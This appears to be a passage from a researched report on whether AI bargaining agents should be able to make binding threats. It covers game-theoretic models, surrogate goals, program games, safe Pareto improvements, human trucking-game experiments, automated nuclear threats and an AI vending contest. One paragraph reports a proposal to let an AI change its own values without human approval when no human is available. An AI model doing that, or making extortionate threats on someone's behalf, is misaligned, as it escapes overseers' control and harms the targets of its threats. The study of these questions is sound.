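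Applied to threats, the winning strategy is conditional restraint, or not threatening those shown to be restricted too while keeping the option against others. A company that is careful with everyone resembles a developer that adopts restrictions alone, and it does well only where recklessness is so dangerous that nobody gains much from it. This is fairly discouraging for a developer that wants to go ahead, without waiting for anyone else, and ship agents that can't make threats.

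The penalties also have to slow the punisher only a little. In the successful case, the punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to lower the cheat's by 1, leaving the cheat at a third of its former speed. When punishment slows both equally, some companies promise to be careful and then aren't. The model also makes detection easy, since a company always knows who has made the promise and what the other did in earlier rounds. The repeated game shows how much the results depend on easy detection.

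Part of the case for voluntary promises doesn't carry over to threats. Han and colleagues prefer promises to a blanket penalty because the penalty discourages risk-taking even where the risks are low and speed benefits everyone. In the chip example, mutual threat-making never benefits everyone, because two threatening agents do worse than two restrained ones whenever p is above zero. A general ban would give up some protection if it also covered retaliation, but it would not stifle anything comparable to useful innovation.

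### Five conditions for cooperation between developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the same race to the bottom and ask what would make companies willing to hold back. They list five conditions that help: companies trust each other to cooperate, mutual cooperation brings large gains, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that takes advantage of the others gains little, and everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

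These conditions come from comparing a company's expected payoffs from cooperating and from taking advantage, given the chance that the other side cooperates. When companies meet only once and p is 5%, a company does better by threatening however likely the other side is to cooperate, so trust alone gives it no reason to hold back. At p = 20%, where the game is Chicken, more trust makes a company less willing to hold back because it expects more victims. Askell and colleagues note that games of this type are an exception to their rule about trust.

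When the game is repeated, a developer's choice again depends on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose δ is 0.95, p is 5%, and each developer either threatens in every round or starts with restraint and abandons it once it sees a breach. If breaches come to light after one round, starting with restraint is better as long as the chance that the other developer does the same is above about 7%. If breaches take five rounds to come to light, that chance must be above about 50%. Quick detection therefore deters cheating and also means that a developer needs much less trust in its rivals to start with restraint.

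A ban on threats meets some of the five conditions in some settings. In ordinary commercial disputes, a company that adopts the ban alone loses 5.5 out of 50, and the company that takes advantage of it gains 10. These amounts matter, but other considerations, such as reputation, could still tip the balance. The benefit of mutual restraint is also modest, at 4.5, so companies have no great urgency to agree. Between states, failed threats could cause enormous losses for everyone, which is a strong reason to cooperate, but a state that gives up threats alone might also lose far more than a company would. Neither companies nor states can trust each other as long as nobody can check what an agent is able to do.

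Askell and colleagues also ask why companies in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, don't reduce safety to a minimum in order to sell sooner. They answer that customers, liability law and regulators have together made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Customers have less reason to punish threat-making. People harmed by a drug stop buying it, but an agent's threats harm the buyer's rivals, so the buyer may be willing to pay more for it.

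Askell and colleagues cite industry bodies as evidence that companies can sometimes police themselves, but these bodies have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose real sanctions. Askell and colleagues also warn that companies may not agree on what counts as a breach, and the blurry definition of a threat makes such disagreement more likely.

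### Choosing an agent to bargain for you

A developer's restriction survives only if customers buy the restricted agent. Economists have studied a similar choice, called strategic delegation, in which people hire a representative partly because of how rivals will react to that representative.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, model two firms whose owners care only about profit but can pay their managers partly for sales. Each manager knows how the other is paid. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner gains by paying for sales, because the other manager expects the firm to produce more and so produces less. Both owners do this, and when their costs are equal, each earns 28% less than if both managers had maximised profit. If the firms compete on price instead, a manager who charges more encourages the other to charge more too, so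 owners pay their managers to be less aggressive, and both firms earn more.

The kind of manager an owner wants therefore depends on whether the other side retreats from aggression or matches it. If targets usually give way, customers will want an agent that threatens, and they may all end up with one even though they would all be better off without them. If targets usually refuse or take their business elsewhere, customers will want a milder agent. Governments face the same choice. Fershtman and Judd compare their owners to governments that use trade policy to make domestic firms more aggressive towards foreign rivals. A government could leave its companies' agents free to threaten for the same reason.

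In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner could order the manager to produce a fixed amount regardless of what the other firm does, which is something like having an agent that never gives in. The other owner would then gain nothing from an aggressive manager. Fershtman and Judd think owners would avoid such orders when demand is uncertain, because they want managers who can respond to the market. A purchasing agent that always ignores threats gives up less flexibility, since it can still respond to prices and supply.

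Delegation can also support cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, show that when everyone can see the instructions players give their agents, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the game's only equilibrium. Mutual restraint is such an outcome. Two companies that can read the instructions given to each other's agents could therefore, in principle, achieve it without a regulator, by telling their agents to hold back if the other agent's instructions do the same. The theorem doesn't establish whether the companies would choose this outcome over one that favours the more demanding of them.

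Hidden instructions are much less effective as commitments. Katz argues in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that a contract others cannot see does not work as a commitment when everyone knows that the owner and agent have the same preferences and that an ordinary contract would solve the problems between them, although it can work when these conditions fail. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) presents a model in which even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. An agent that wants to profit from a threat it cannot withdraw has to make that fact very clear, which also shows everyone else what kind of agent it is.

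Counterparties can use this information to refuse to deal with threatening agents. Suppose a threatening agent gets 60 from each restricted agent that deals with it and nothing from those that refuse. Once more than one in six refuse, its average falls below the 50 that a restricted agent gets. If it can still get 40 elsewhere when refused, more than half have to refuse. A restricted agent that deals with the threatening agent gets 40, so refusing makes sense only if it can get more from someone else. A company buying standard parts usually can. The two electronics companies can't avoid each other, since they want chips from the same factory, and a state can't choose its neighbours.

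Some customers might not want a threatening agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than they did in person, perhaps because the agent kept them from acting on their emotions during the game. It also mentions work in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat, so delegation could either reduce or increase demand for threatening agents.

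### Whether the loose standard or the strict one spreads

Governments may compete to attract mobile companies by relaxing their rules. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally relocate easily, and that a national law might therefore set off competition between regulators without making anyone more careful. If a country banned threat-making agents, developers could move abroad and sell the same agents from there.

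Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose strict limits on car emissions spread well beyond its borders. Carmakers did not want to lose a large market, and making every car to the strict standard was often simpler than making two kinds. Companies that already meet a strict rule also have reason to want their competitors held to it.

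AI agents fit this pattern only in part. A developer can turn an ability on or off by changing a setting, so it could sell a restricted agent in one country and an unrestricted one in the next at almost no extra cost. That removes much of the reason carmakers standardised. A rule tied to where a developer sells its agents would therefore probably not spread far.

A rule about whom agents may threaten has better prospects, because bargaining crosses borders in a way that driving a car does not. If a large market bans agents that can make binding threats, including foreign agents negotiating with its companies, customers who want access have to use a restricted agent there. On the figures above, a restricted agent would be the better choice for a customer who has to use one agent everywhere and makes more than a sixth of their deals in that market. If customers can use different agents in different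 markets, the rule protects only the companies inside the market that adopts it.

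## Designs meant to protect an agent that does not threaten

A developer whose rivals are free to ship threatening agents can try to build protection into its own. The design might recover the 10 that the lone adopter in the worked example loses to a threatening rival, or it might only limit the damage when talks fail. It can help a lone adopter only if it works when nobody else uses it.

### Never giving in

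As in the bargaining model, a visible policy of refusal deters a careful rival. But some rivals will commit without checking the policy, some will think it is a bluff, and some will already have locked in a threat. The adopter gets 50 from a rival that backs off and −30 from one that attacks, so if a share q of rivals attack anyway, it averages 50 − 80q.

To escape exploitation, the adopter has to expect more than two threatening agents do when they deal with each other. They expect 45.5 if p, the chance that their talks fail, is 5%, and 32 if p is 20%. The adopter does better than this if q is below 5.6% in the first case or 22.5% in the second. Among established companies that read each other's published policies, q could well be that low. It would probably be higher among agents whose owners set them up once and never check whom they are dealing with.

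Making an exception for rivals that have already locked in a threat gives every rival a reason to lock in early, even though giving way to such a rival yields 40 instead of −30. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each has a favourite slot, worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 to both, and no meeting is worth nothing. Suppose each person believes that the other's assistant will insist on its owner's favourite slot unless it faces an assistant that cannot budge. The best reply is then an assistant that cannot budge, so both people send one and no meeting takes place.

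The policy also needs a definition of a threat. In instructions for language models, Oesterheld and colleagues list some threats worth giving in to, such as an employee's threat to join a competitor unless she gets a raise, or a competitor's threat to open a store nearby unless he gets a 15% discount. Either might have planned to do this anyway. An agent that refuses anything phrased as an ultimatum will lose good staff, while one that gives in when people really have such plans encourages rivals to present their threats as plans.

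Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, raises a different worry, that a policy that makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts it, to deter others from following. The punishment would fall on something the adopter really cares about. He doesn't think this settles the matter. The worry applies mainly to threateners who deal with many targets, because a company with one rival gains little from making an example of it.

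Rivals must see the policy in time and believe that the owner won't overrule the agent when the freight capacity is about to disappear. If they do, a self-interested developer has good reason to adopt the policy alone. Some developers may have partly done so by accident. In early trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models tended never to give in to threats. The researchers wanted more varied behaviour for their experiment and got it by rewriting the prompt, so the tendency was hardly a commitment.

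### Reading the other agent's program

Tennenholtz's program games, in which each player's program can read the other's before acting, allow a more flexible policy. A program for conditional restraint could be this short:

```
If the other agent's program is identical to this one:
    make no threats
Otherwise:
    make a binding threat
```

Two agents that run this program get 50 each. An owner who switches to an agent that always threatens triggers the program's last line and expects 45.5 or 32, depending on p. An owner who switches to an agent that never threatens gets 40. Neither switch improves on 50, so restraint is stable even between companies that meet only once. Nobody has to wait for a breach to be discovered, and the penalty is credible even when p is high because the program has already committed to it.

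A developer could also release this agent first. Against a rival that always threatens, it does exactly as well as an ordinary threatening agent, and it does better whenever it meets a copy of itself. However, the program's last line is itself a binding threat, so an agent that can't make threats can't run it. The developer could replace that line with a refusal to deal, but that suits only customers who have another supplier.

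The program also threatens agents that never threaten anybody, because their code differs from its own. If it spared them, owners would have no reason to prefer a conditional agent to a harmless one, and once harmless agents were common, threatening would become advantageous again. Requiring an exact match also means that when two developers want the same thing but write different code, each agent will treat the other as hostile unless the developers agree on a template. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other exactly and recognise such a template, which they call an idealised setting. Modern AI agents are far too opaque to be read this way.

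Even with perfect inspection, the two sides must still settle which deal the programs should enforce. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) summarise results showing that commitments of this kind can support any achievable outcome, as long as each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself. An even split of the chips qualifies, and so does 60 to 40. In a game of Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a coin toss to decide who swerves. Likewise, a company that expects to win 60 by threatening will see no gain in a program that gives it 50.

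### Giving threats a harmless target

The third design tries to make a carried-out threat harmless without changing the threatener's prospects. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. In Baumann's example, Alice cares about money and even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants nobody to make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A criminal can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses and he goes ahead, she loses nothing she originally cared about. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal otherwise leaves her life unchanged.

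In the chip dispute, the second company could give its agent a surrogate goal, so that the agent treats the rival's burning $1 million as exactly as bad as the rival's spending $1 million on sabotage. The rival can then threaten to burn the money, at the same cost to itself and with the same chance of success. If the agent gives way, its owner still gets 40 instead of 50. If it refuses, the rival burns the money and the owner gets 0 instead of −30. If one threat in seven ends in breakdown, the owner's expected payoff is about 34, compared with 30 without the surrogate goal.

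A surrogate goal therefore reduces the harm from threats without stopping extortion, as Baumann acknowledges. He argues that it should make threats neither more nor less attractive, since hurting threateners invites punishment and helping them invites more threats. But if threatening the surrogate is exactly as attractive as threatening the real goal, the threatener has no reason to choose the harmless threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) calculates the target's gain as the probability that the threat is carried out, times the harm it would do, times the probability that the threatener finds the surrogate easier to attack. If the harm is 30, the threat is carried out one time in seven, and there is an even chance that the surrogate is easier to attack, the gain is about 2.

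Making the surrogate cheaper to attack raises that probability but also strengthens the threatener's position. Suppose the agent treats the burning of a smaller sum as equally bad, and burning it costs the threatener 6 instead of 10. The split then moves from 40–60 to 38–62, and the agent gains from adopting the surrogate only if more than one threat in sixteen ends in breakdown.

### Objections to surrogate goals

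The rival might threaten sabotage and burning money at once, at a cost of 10 each. The agent would then see a harm of 60, its owner's share would fall from 40 to 30, and the launch would be in danger again. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as a sphere that the agent considers worse the larger it is, so that a rival who wants to raise the stakes makes a bigger sphere instead of threatening the original goal. This protects the launch but not the owner's share. He also mentions a proposal by Stuart Armstrong to cap how bad the agent can consider any outcome, which would limit the size of threats.

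Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, so that the rival does better by aiming at the surrogate. They note that a rival may ignore the surrogate through incompetence, in which case the agent won't respond to real sabotage as its owner would want. The adjustment also means that a rival's disbelief in the surrogate goal leaves the owner worse off, as disbelief does with an agent that never gives in. Without the adjustment, disbelief would do no harm, because the agent would react to ordinary threats as it always did.

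Owners may also want to drop the surrogate goal. Baumann observes that once Alice has the goal, she would prefer that nobody knew about it, because people who know can use it against her, and she might want to delete it. He recommends announcing the change beforehand or building AI systems with the surrogate goal from the start. Third parties may also lead the rival to prefer the original threat. If the rival buys up freight capacity, other shippers suffer too and may press the target to settle, but they don't care whether the rival burns its money.

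A surrogate goal suits a lone adopter because the agent needs no ability to threaten and the rival doesn't have to adopt anything. The rival also loses nothing by going along, so it has little reason to retaliate. It does need to be able to verify that the agent treats the surrogate as seriously as the original goal. Customers benefit only modestly, and only when talks fail, so a developer might find the benefit hard to advertise.

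Baumann thinks that an agent could first adopt a surrogate goal and then a policy of never giving in, so that any punishment for the policy would target the surrogate goal. If this worked perfectly, a stubborn agent would average 50 − 50q, and at p = 5% it could tolerate 9% rather than 5.6% of rivals attacking anyway.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues' 2026 experiment tested whether language models can be made to behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it says it will burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. The model chooses whether to give in, and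 a method succeeds if the model gives in to the harmless threat as often as it gave in to the ordinary one before the method was applied.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and early 2024. The simplest method was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. Another, applied only to GPT-3.5, was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In a three-step method, the model checked whether a text contained a threat to burn money, rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The model making the final choice never saw that the threat was harmless, because the researchers worried that knowing this would make it less inclined to give in. They also tried the three-step method with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

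Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers worked better than on answers from the stronger GPT-4. The three-step method was unreliable on GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 when it could not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores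 on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on those scores.

These results are encouraging for the target's half of the design. But the scenarios had no live threatener, so they don't show whether a rival would choose the harmless threat, and the models could only give in or refuse. Before the researchers added instructions against it, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so a rival might have got its way with any threat. The best method is also fairly easy to undo, because the model inside the three-step system gives no weight to burnt money and the owner could remove the surrounding steps at any time.

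### Improvements that are safe for both sides

The surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who instruct representatives to play a game for them. They call a change to the instructions safe if every one of these people is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

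In their example, two countries want the same desert and appoint commissions to decide what to do. If both send armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If one sends its army and the other only defends its borders, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both only defend, each gets 1. Having no army is worse whatever the other side does. The countries can instead tell their commissions to choose only between sending an unarmed leader to claim the desert and not claiming it, and to treat a double claim as if it were worth −3. The commissions face the same choice, but a double claim now causes no war and is really worth 1 to each country.

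In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each country sends its army a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.75. War breaks out one time in sixteen. Replacing war with an outcome that is better by 4 for each country raises that payoff by 0.25, to 1. The countries don't need to know any of these probabilities to see that the new instructions are better.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption can fail if the commissions can make further commitments of their own, as AI agents might.

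Neither country can safely do this alone, since a country without an army gets −5 if the other sends one. Each therefore instructs its commission to play the new game if the other side's instruction is analogous and to send the army otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions form an equilibrium as long as ordinary play would have given each side at least what it could guarantee itself. In some other games, one side can make a safe improvement by itself. That side might prefer to commit to whatever suits it best, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may refuse to go along with obvious trickery, to protect its reputation or out of a sense of fairness.

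DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who have beliefs about each other would individually choose such arrangements. Their programs first work out what would happen under each side's ordinary program. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they act as the ordinary programs would. A player who is sure that others won't punish this willingness to renegotiate always expects to do at least as well with some program of this kind as without one. Under similar assumptions, players are also willing to guarantee each other at least the lowest payoff they could get in any outcome without waste. In the meeting example, both people get 1 instead of 0. If two companies dividing 100 have both made threats and talks fail, each would get at least 0 instead of −40.

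A developer could therefore adopt renegotiation alone without an expected loss, though it gains nothing until rivals adopt it too. But renegotiation makes threats safer to use. With the floor at 0, two threatening agents expect 50 − 50p each, and p must exceed 20%, instead of 11%, for a lone adopter of a restriction to do better than it would by threatening too. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a related concern, that agents who expect mild conflict may start with higher demands. It suggests that counterparts will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and it treats the exact condition as an open question.

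Money can extend these arrangements to more disputes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a game of Chicken in which a crash is worth −9 to each driver and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The drivers agree that if both dare, they will take a peaceful outcome instead and pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security, leaving each as badly off as in a crash. They sell the security in advance and split the price. If each driver dares one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds. In simulations with 50,000 random games of each size, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use.

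Some arrangements need less inspection because others can check them by watching what happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises of this kind in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, including "disarmament", a commitment not to take certain actions. A restriction on threats is one such promise, but a company that sees it broken may already face a locked payment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if they are in place before an agent makes other bargaining commitments. It also warns that a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting them. If a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, and a conflict leaves no human to ask, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal when it most needs one. The group proposes an exception for that case.

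## Experiments with people who can or cannot threaten

In Nash's theory, a threat moves money from one side to the other and nobody has to carry it out. Psychologists have tested whether people behave this way by giving them the means to hurt each other and observing what they do. The best-known test is a game about two trucking companies, which Deutsch and Krauss of Bell Telephone Laboratories first described in 1960. Their *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (1962) added two versions.

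### The trucking game

Two players, Acme and Bolt, each had to drive a truck to a destination 20 times. A trip paid 60 cents in imaginary money, minus one cent for every second it took. The short route included a one-lane stretch that the trucks entered from opposite ends, so one of them had to wait. Either player could take a longer road instead, but that lost 10 cents a trip, according to the textbook account from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. The players were clerical and supervisory workers who sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk to each other. The researchers told them to earn as much as possible for themselves and not to worry about the other player's profit.

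A player with a gate could close it at one end of the one-lane stretch, which forced the other truck to back up and go the long way round. Some pairs had no gates, in some only Acme had one, and in others both players did. Sixteen pairs played under each condition. Their average totals over the 20 trips were:

| | Acme | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| **No gates** | +$1.22 | +$0.81 |
| **Only Acme has a gate** | −$1.19 | −$2.87 |
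| **Both have gates** | −$4.07 | −$4.69 |

The player without a gate did worse than its opponent, which had one, but much better than either player did when both had gates. This resembles the case in the worked example where talks between two threatening agents fail so often that a lone adopter is better off than it would be if it also made threats.

The results support a restriction even more strongly than that. In the worked example, an agent that threatens a restricted one gets 60 instead of 50, so each side is always tempted to drop mutual restraint. In the experiment, by contrast, Acme's gate turned a gain of $1.22 into a loss of $1.19, and having a gate left a player worse off whether or not the other player had one. If all bargaining went like this, companies would avoid threat-making agents out of self-interest, provided they could work out what the agents were costing them.

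People might not realize that they would do better without a gate. When only Acme had one, it finished $1.68 ahead of Bolt, and a company that judges its purchasing agent by whether the agent beat the other side would be pleased. The players also didn't choose whether to have gates, so the game doesn't show whether people would turn one down.

Each player could always take the long road, and a gate couldn't make that option any worse. A player who took it on every trip would have lost $2.00 in total. Bolt lost $2.87 when only Acme had a gate, and each player lost more than $4.00 when both had gates. The extra losses came from time spent blocking each other and backing up. Bolt could have limited its losses by giving up on the short route at once, as a rational target in Nash's theory would if it had nothing better.

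Deutsch and Krauss assumed that people whose interests conflict will make threats if they can, and that the target will see this as hostile and either threaten back or refuse to yield, according to Ramsey's *Social Psychological Threat Research*, a 1974 review for the US Office of Naval Research. *The Face of Bargaining*, a 1961 paper on the game, discusses the results partly in terms of the players' need to save face. In an everyday example from PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology*, most people would agree to water a neighbour's plants, but not if the neighbour threatened to leave a television on at full volume while away.

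This stubbornness cost the players money, but it also made threats unprofitable. An AI agent may not care about losing face. If it only compares payoffs, it will give way more readily than Bolt did, and a rival's threat will work better against it.

Pairs who were free to talk did no better than pairs who couldn't. When the researchers required the players to say something on every trip, only the pairs with one gate improved, and PsyBlog reports that they did nearly as well as pairs with no gates. Pairs with two gates still did badly. AI agents usually negotiate in words, so the version with compulsory talk is probably the closest to their situation. It is also the version in which an unarmed player has the least to fear. In later work that Ramsey reviews, players did better if the researchers had coached them to make fair proposals, and talking after a deadlock helped more than talking before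 one.

### Doubts about the gates and the money

A gate is a crude stand-in for a binding threat. Closing it harms the other player immediately, whereas a threat is only a warning of harm. The owner could also reopen the gate, so neither player was committed to anything. Players without gates could still block the road by refusing to back up, so even the pairs with no gates had a way to harm each other.

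Critics soon raised such doubts. Borah (1963) ran his own experiment and disputed the conclusion that the ability to threaten is what makes bargaining harder. Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) changed the game and found that threats sometimes helped players coordinate. This makes sense for a one-lane road, where much of the difficulty is deciding who goes first. A player who says "let me through or I'll fine you" is also proposing an order.

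Kelley (1965) stressed that a target's reaction depends on whether the threat seems legitimate and on the need behind it. By 1973, Deutsch himself was warning against treating the damage from threats as inevitable. According to Ramsey, Deutsch thought targets may accept a threat from someone with higher status or a greater need. A supplier who threatens to stop deliveries over an unpaid bill will probably meet less resistance than a company that threatens to ruin a product launch. Developers might therefore find customers more willing to give up extortion than penalties for broken promises.

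Imaginary money is a more serious problem. Players with nothing to lose may have treated the game as a contest and enjoyed blocking each other. Gallo (1966) had some pairs play a modified version for real money and others for imaginary money, and the real-money pairs cooperated much more.

These findings weaken the case for adopting a restriction alone. In the trucking game, being the only unarmed player looked tolerable because two armed players did so badly. If people with something at stake handle their threats more carefully, then p, the chance of breakdown, is lower than the original game suggests, and a restriction is more likely to lead to exploitation.

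Some other details seem to matter less. Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, had 192 students in Scotland play 30 rounds of a game derived from the trucking game. It made no difference whether the pairs were men or women, or whether the players had full information about each other's payoffs. The second result is mildly reassuring for applying Nash's theory, which assumes full information. Mack also tested the students on 53 personality traits and found signs that six were related to how they played. With so many traits and several measures of play, some of these links could easily be due to chance.

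### Unequal power and the fear of retaliation

Other experiments are closer to the situation of an agent that can't make threats facing a rival that can. Guyer and Rapoport (1970) studied a game in which the ordinary outcome favours one player. The other player can't get a better result directly but can press the favoured player to share by choosing an option that leaves both worse off. Players who were likely to carry out such threats won more concessions. This supports the claim that credible threats win concessions, and a restriction takes away that credibility. The advantage came from players' own inclinations, as nothing bound them to carry out their threats. An agent that visibly can't back down would presumably do even better against an opponent that gives way.

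People with more power also threaten more. In a 1965 study that Ramsey describes, Hornstein had people bargain in equal and unequal pairs. Those with much greater resources made more threats against weak opponents. Threats were considerably rarer when the two sides were more equal, even when both could do a lot of damage. In several other experiments, people with a clear advantage preferred threats to promises. People relied on threats much less when they would lose more by punishing the target, as the bargaining model would predict.

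When only one of two agents can threaten, their power to threaten is about as unequal as possible, so this evidence suggests that the other agent will receive more threats than if it could threaten back. But Ramsey also reports that bargaining in Hornstein's study was more profitable when threats were small and unequal. Both results can hold because equals may seldom threaten each other but still do a lot of damage when they do. In the population model, too, threats become rarer as mutual threats become more dangerous.

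Sociologist Edward Lawler and colleagues tested this more directly in the 1980s. They compared two theories of what happens when both sides can do more harm. According to deterrence theory, each side fears retaliation more and attacks less often, while according to conflict-spiral theory, each side expects an attack and so attacks sooner. Their bargaining experiments mostly favoured deterrence. When the two sides were equally able to harm each other, increasing that ability led to fewer attacks. Unequal pairs were more hostile than equal ones.

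This seems to conflict with the trucking game, in which players lost more when both had gates than when only one did. The size of the harm might explain the difference. A player shut out of the short route lost 10 cents of imaginary money on the trip, which was probably enough to annoy them but too little to frighten them. If so, a developer can safely give up small threats, since having them mostly leads to pointless fights, but should think harder about giving up the ability to retaliate against serious ones. An agent that could answer an attack but not start one might keep most of the deterrence Lawler found. It would still need some way to tell an attack from a justified response, and experiments with clearly defined fines don't test that.

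### From small stakes to companies and states

Most of these players were students or office workers playing for little or nothing. They bargained for about an hour at most with someone they would not have to deal with again, and nobody else was affected. A company's managers would have to explain to its owners why they spent $1 million on sabotage. A company also employs professional negotiators and can often find another supplier. The chip factory in the running example has no such substitute, but even there the two companies could hire lawyers and wait a month, while a trucking player lost a cent every second. These differences suggest that companies would waste less than the players did.

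States may be more like the players because their leaders nearly always have an audience. In a 1968 experiment by Brown, which Ramsey summarises, people who had lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat. If states fail to agree, the result can also be far worse than a detour, so the same stubbornness could do much more harm. But fear of a very large loss could restrain them, as it seems to have restrained the equal pairs in Lawler's experiments.

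The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how large p would be for AI agents acting for companies or states. They are better evidence about the direction of effects, because laboratory researchers can give only one side the ability to threaten while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with two governments. The trucking game shows that the ability to threaten can hurt the person who has it, and the work on unequal pairs shows that being the weaker side makes a person more likely to be threatened.

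### Threats carried out by a machine

None of these games involved a threat that the threatener couldn't withdraw. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied such a threat in *Delegating Destruction*. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

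This comparison is useful because a restriction on AI threats would still let a state's leaders make threats themselves, so the state would lose only whatever the AI adds.

The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Respondents who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20% compared with 10.9%). Still, 42% to 47% of the two groups supported crossing it. Support was 54% when Putin only hinted at the danger without mentioning nuclear weapons, so an explicit threat from a human leader reduced support at least as much as the automated system did.

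The first study included a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would decide, which may have exaggerated the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was again more believable. It also seemed to make people more willing to back down, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

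In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz tested the toned-down version on 117 British Members of Parliament, each of whom read both threats in random order. The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they didn't find the automated threat more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% either way. This is odd if automation works by making threats credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. With only 117 MPs, the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

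A state that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear threats therefore seems to give up a modest advantage. The advantage may be smaller in practice than in the survey, because a real government would have to convince its rivals that the system was switched on and that nobody would override it. The study also measures only how the target reacts. Britain's own forces were the same in both versions, so the study didn't test whether a country that renounces automated threats would face more of them.

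Automating the threat also provoked less backlash than Schwartz and Horowitz expected. In the public samples, the automated threat didn't make people significantly more alarmed about Russia, more willing to spend on defence or more opposed to giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Alarm was already high when Putin was in charge, so there may have been little room for it to rise. The public did think an accidental launch was more likely with the automated system, by about 13 points in the first study. That fear might make voters in the threatening country oppose such a system, but it might also make the target more eager to give way. The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents, which suggests politicians may be less reluctant than the public to put a machine in charge.

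## Experiments with AI agents competing against each other

In the survey of British MPs, a machine carried out a threat that a human leader had made. Researchers have also put language models in charge of rival businesses and rival states to see whether they make threats unprompted. The stakes are imaginary, as in the trucking game, but the players are the kind of software that the two electronics companies would send to bargain.

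### The vending-machine contest

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses, built the Vending-Bench simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent in the single-player version runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It manages stock and prices, pays daily fees, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Scores are averaged over five runs. The news site Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

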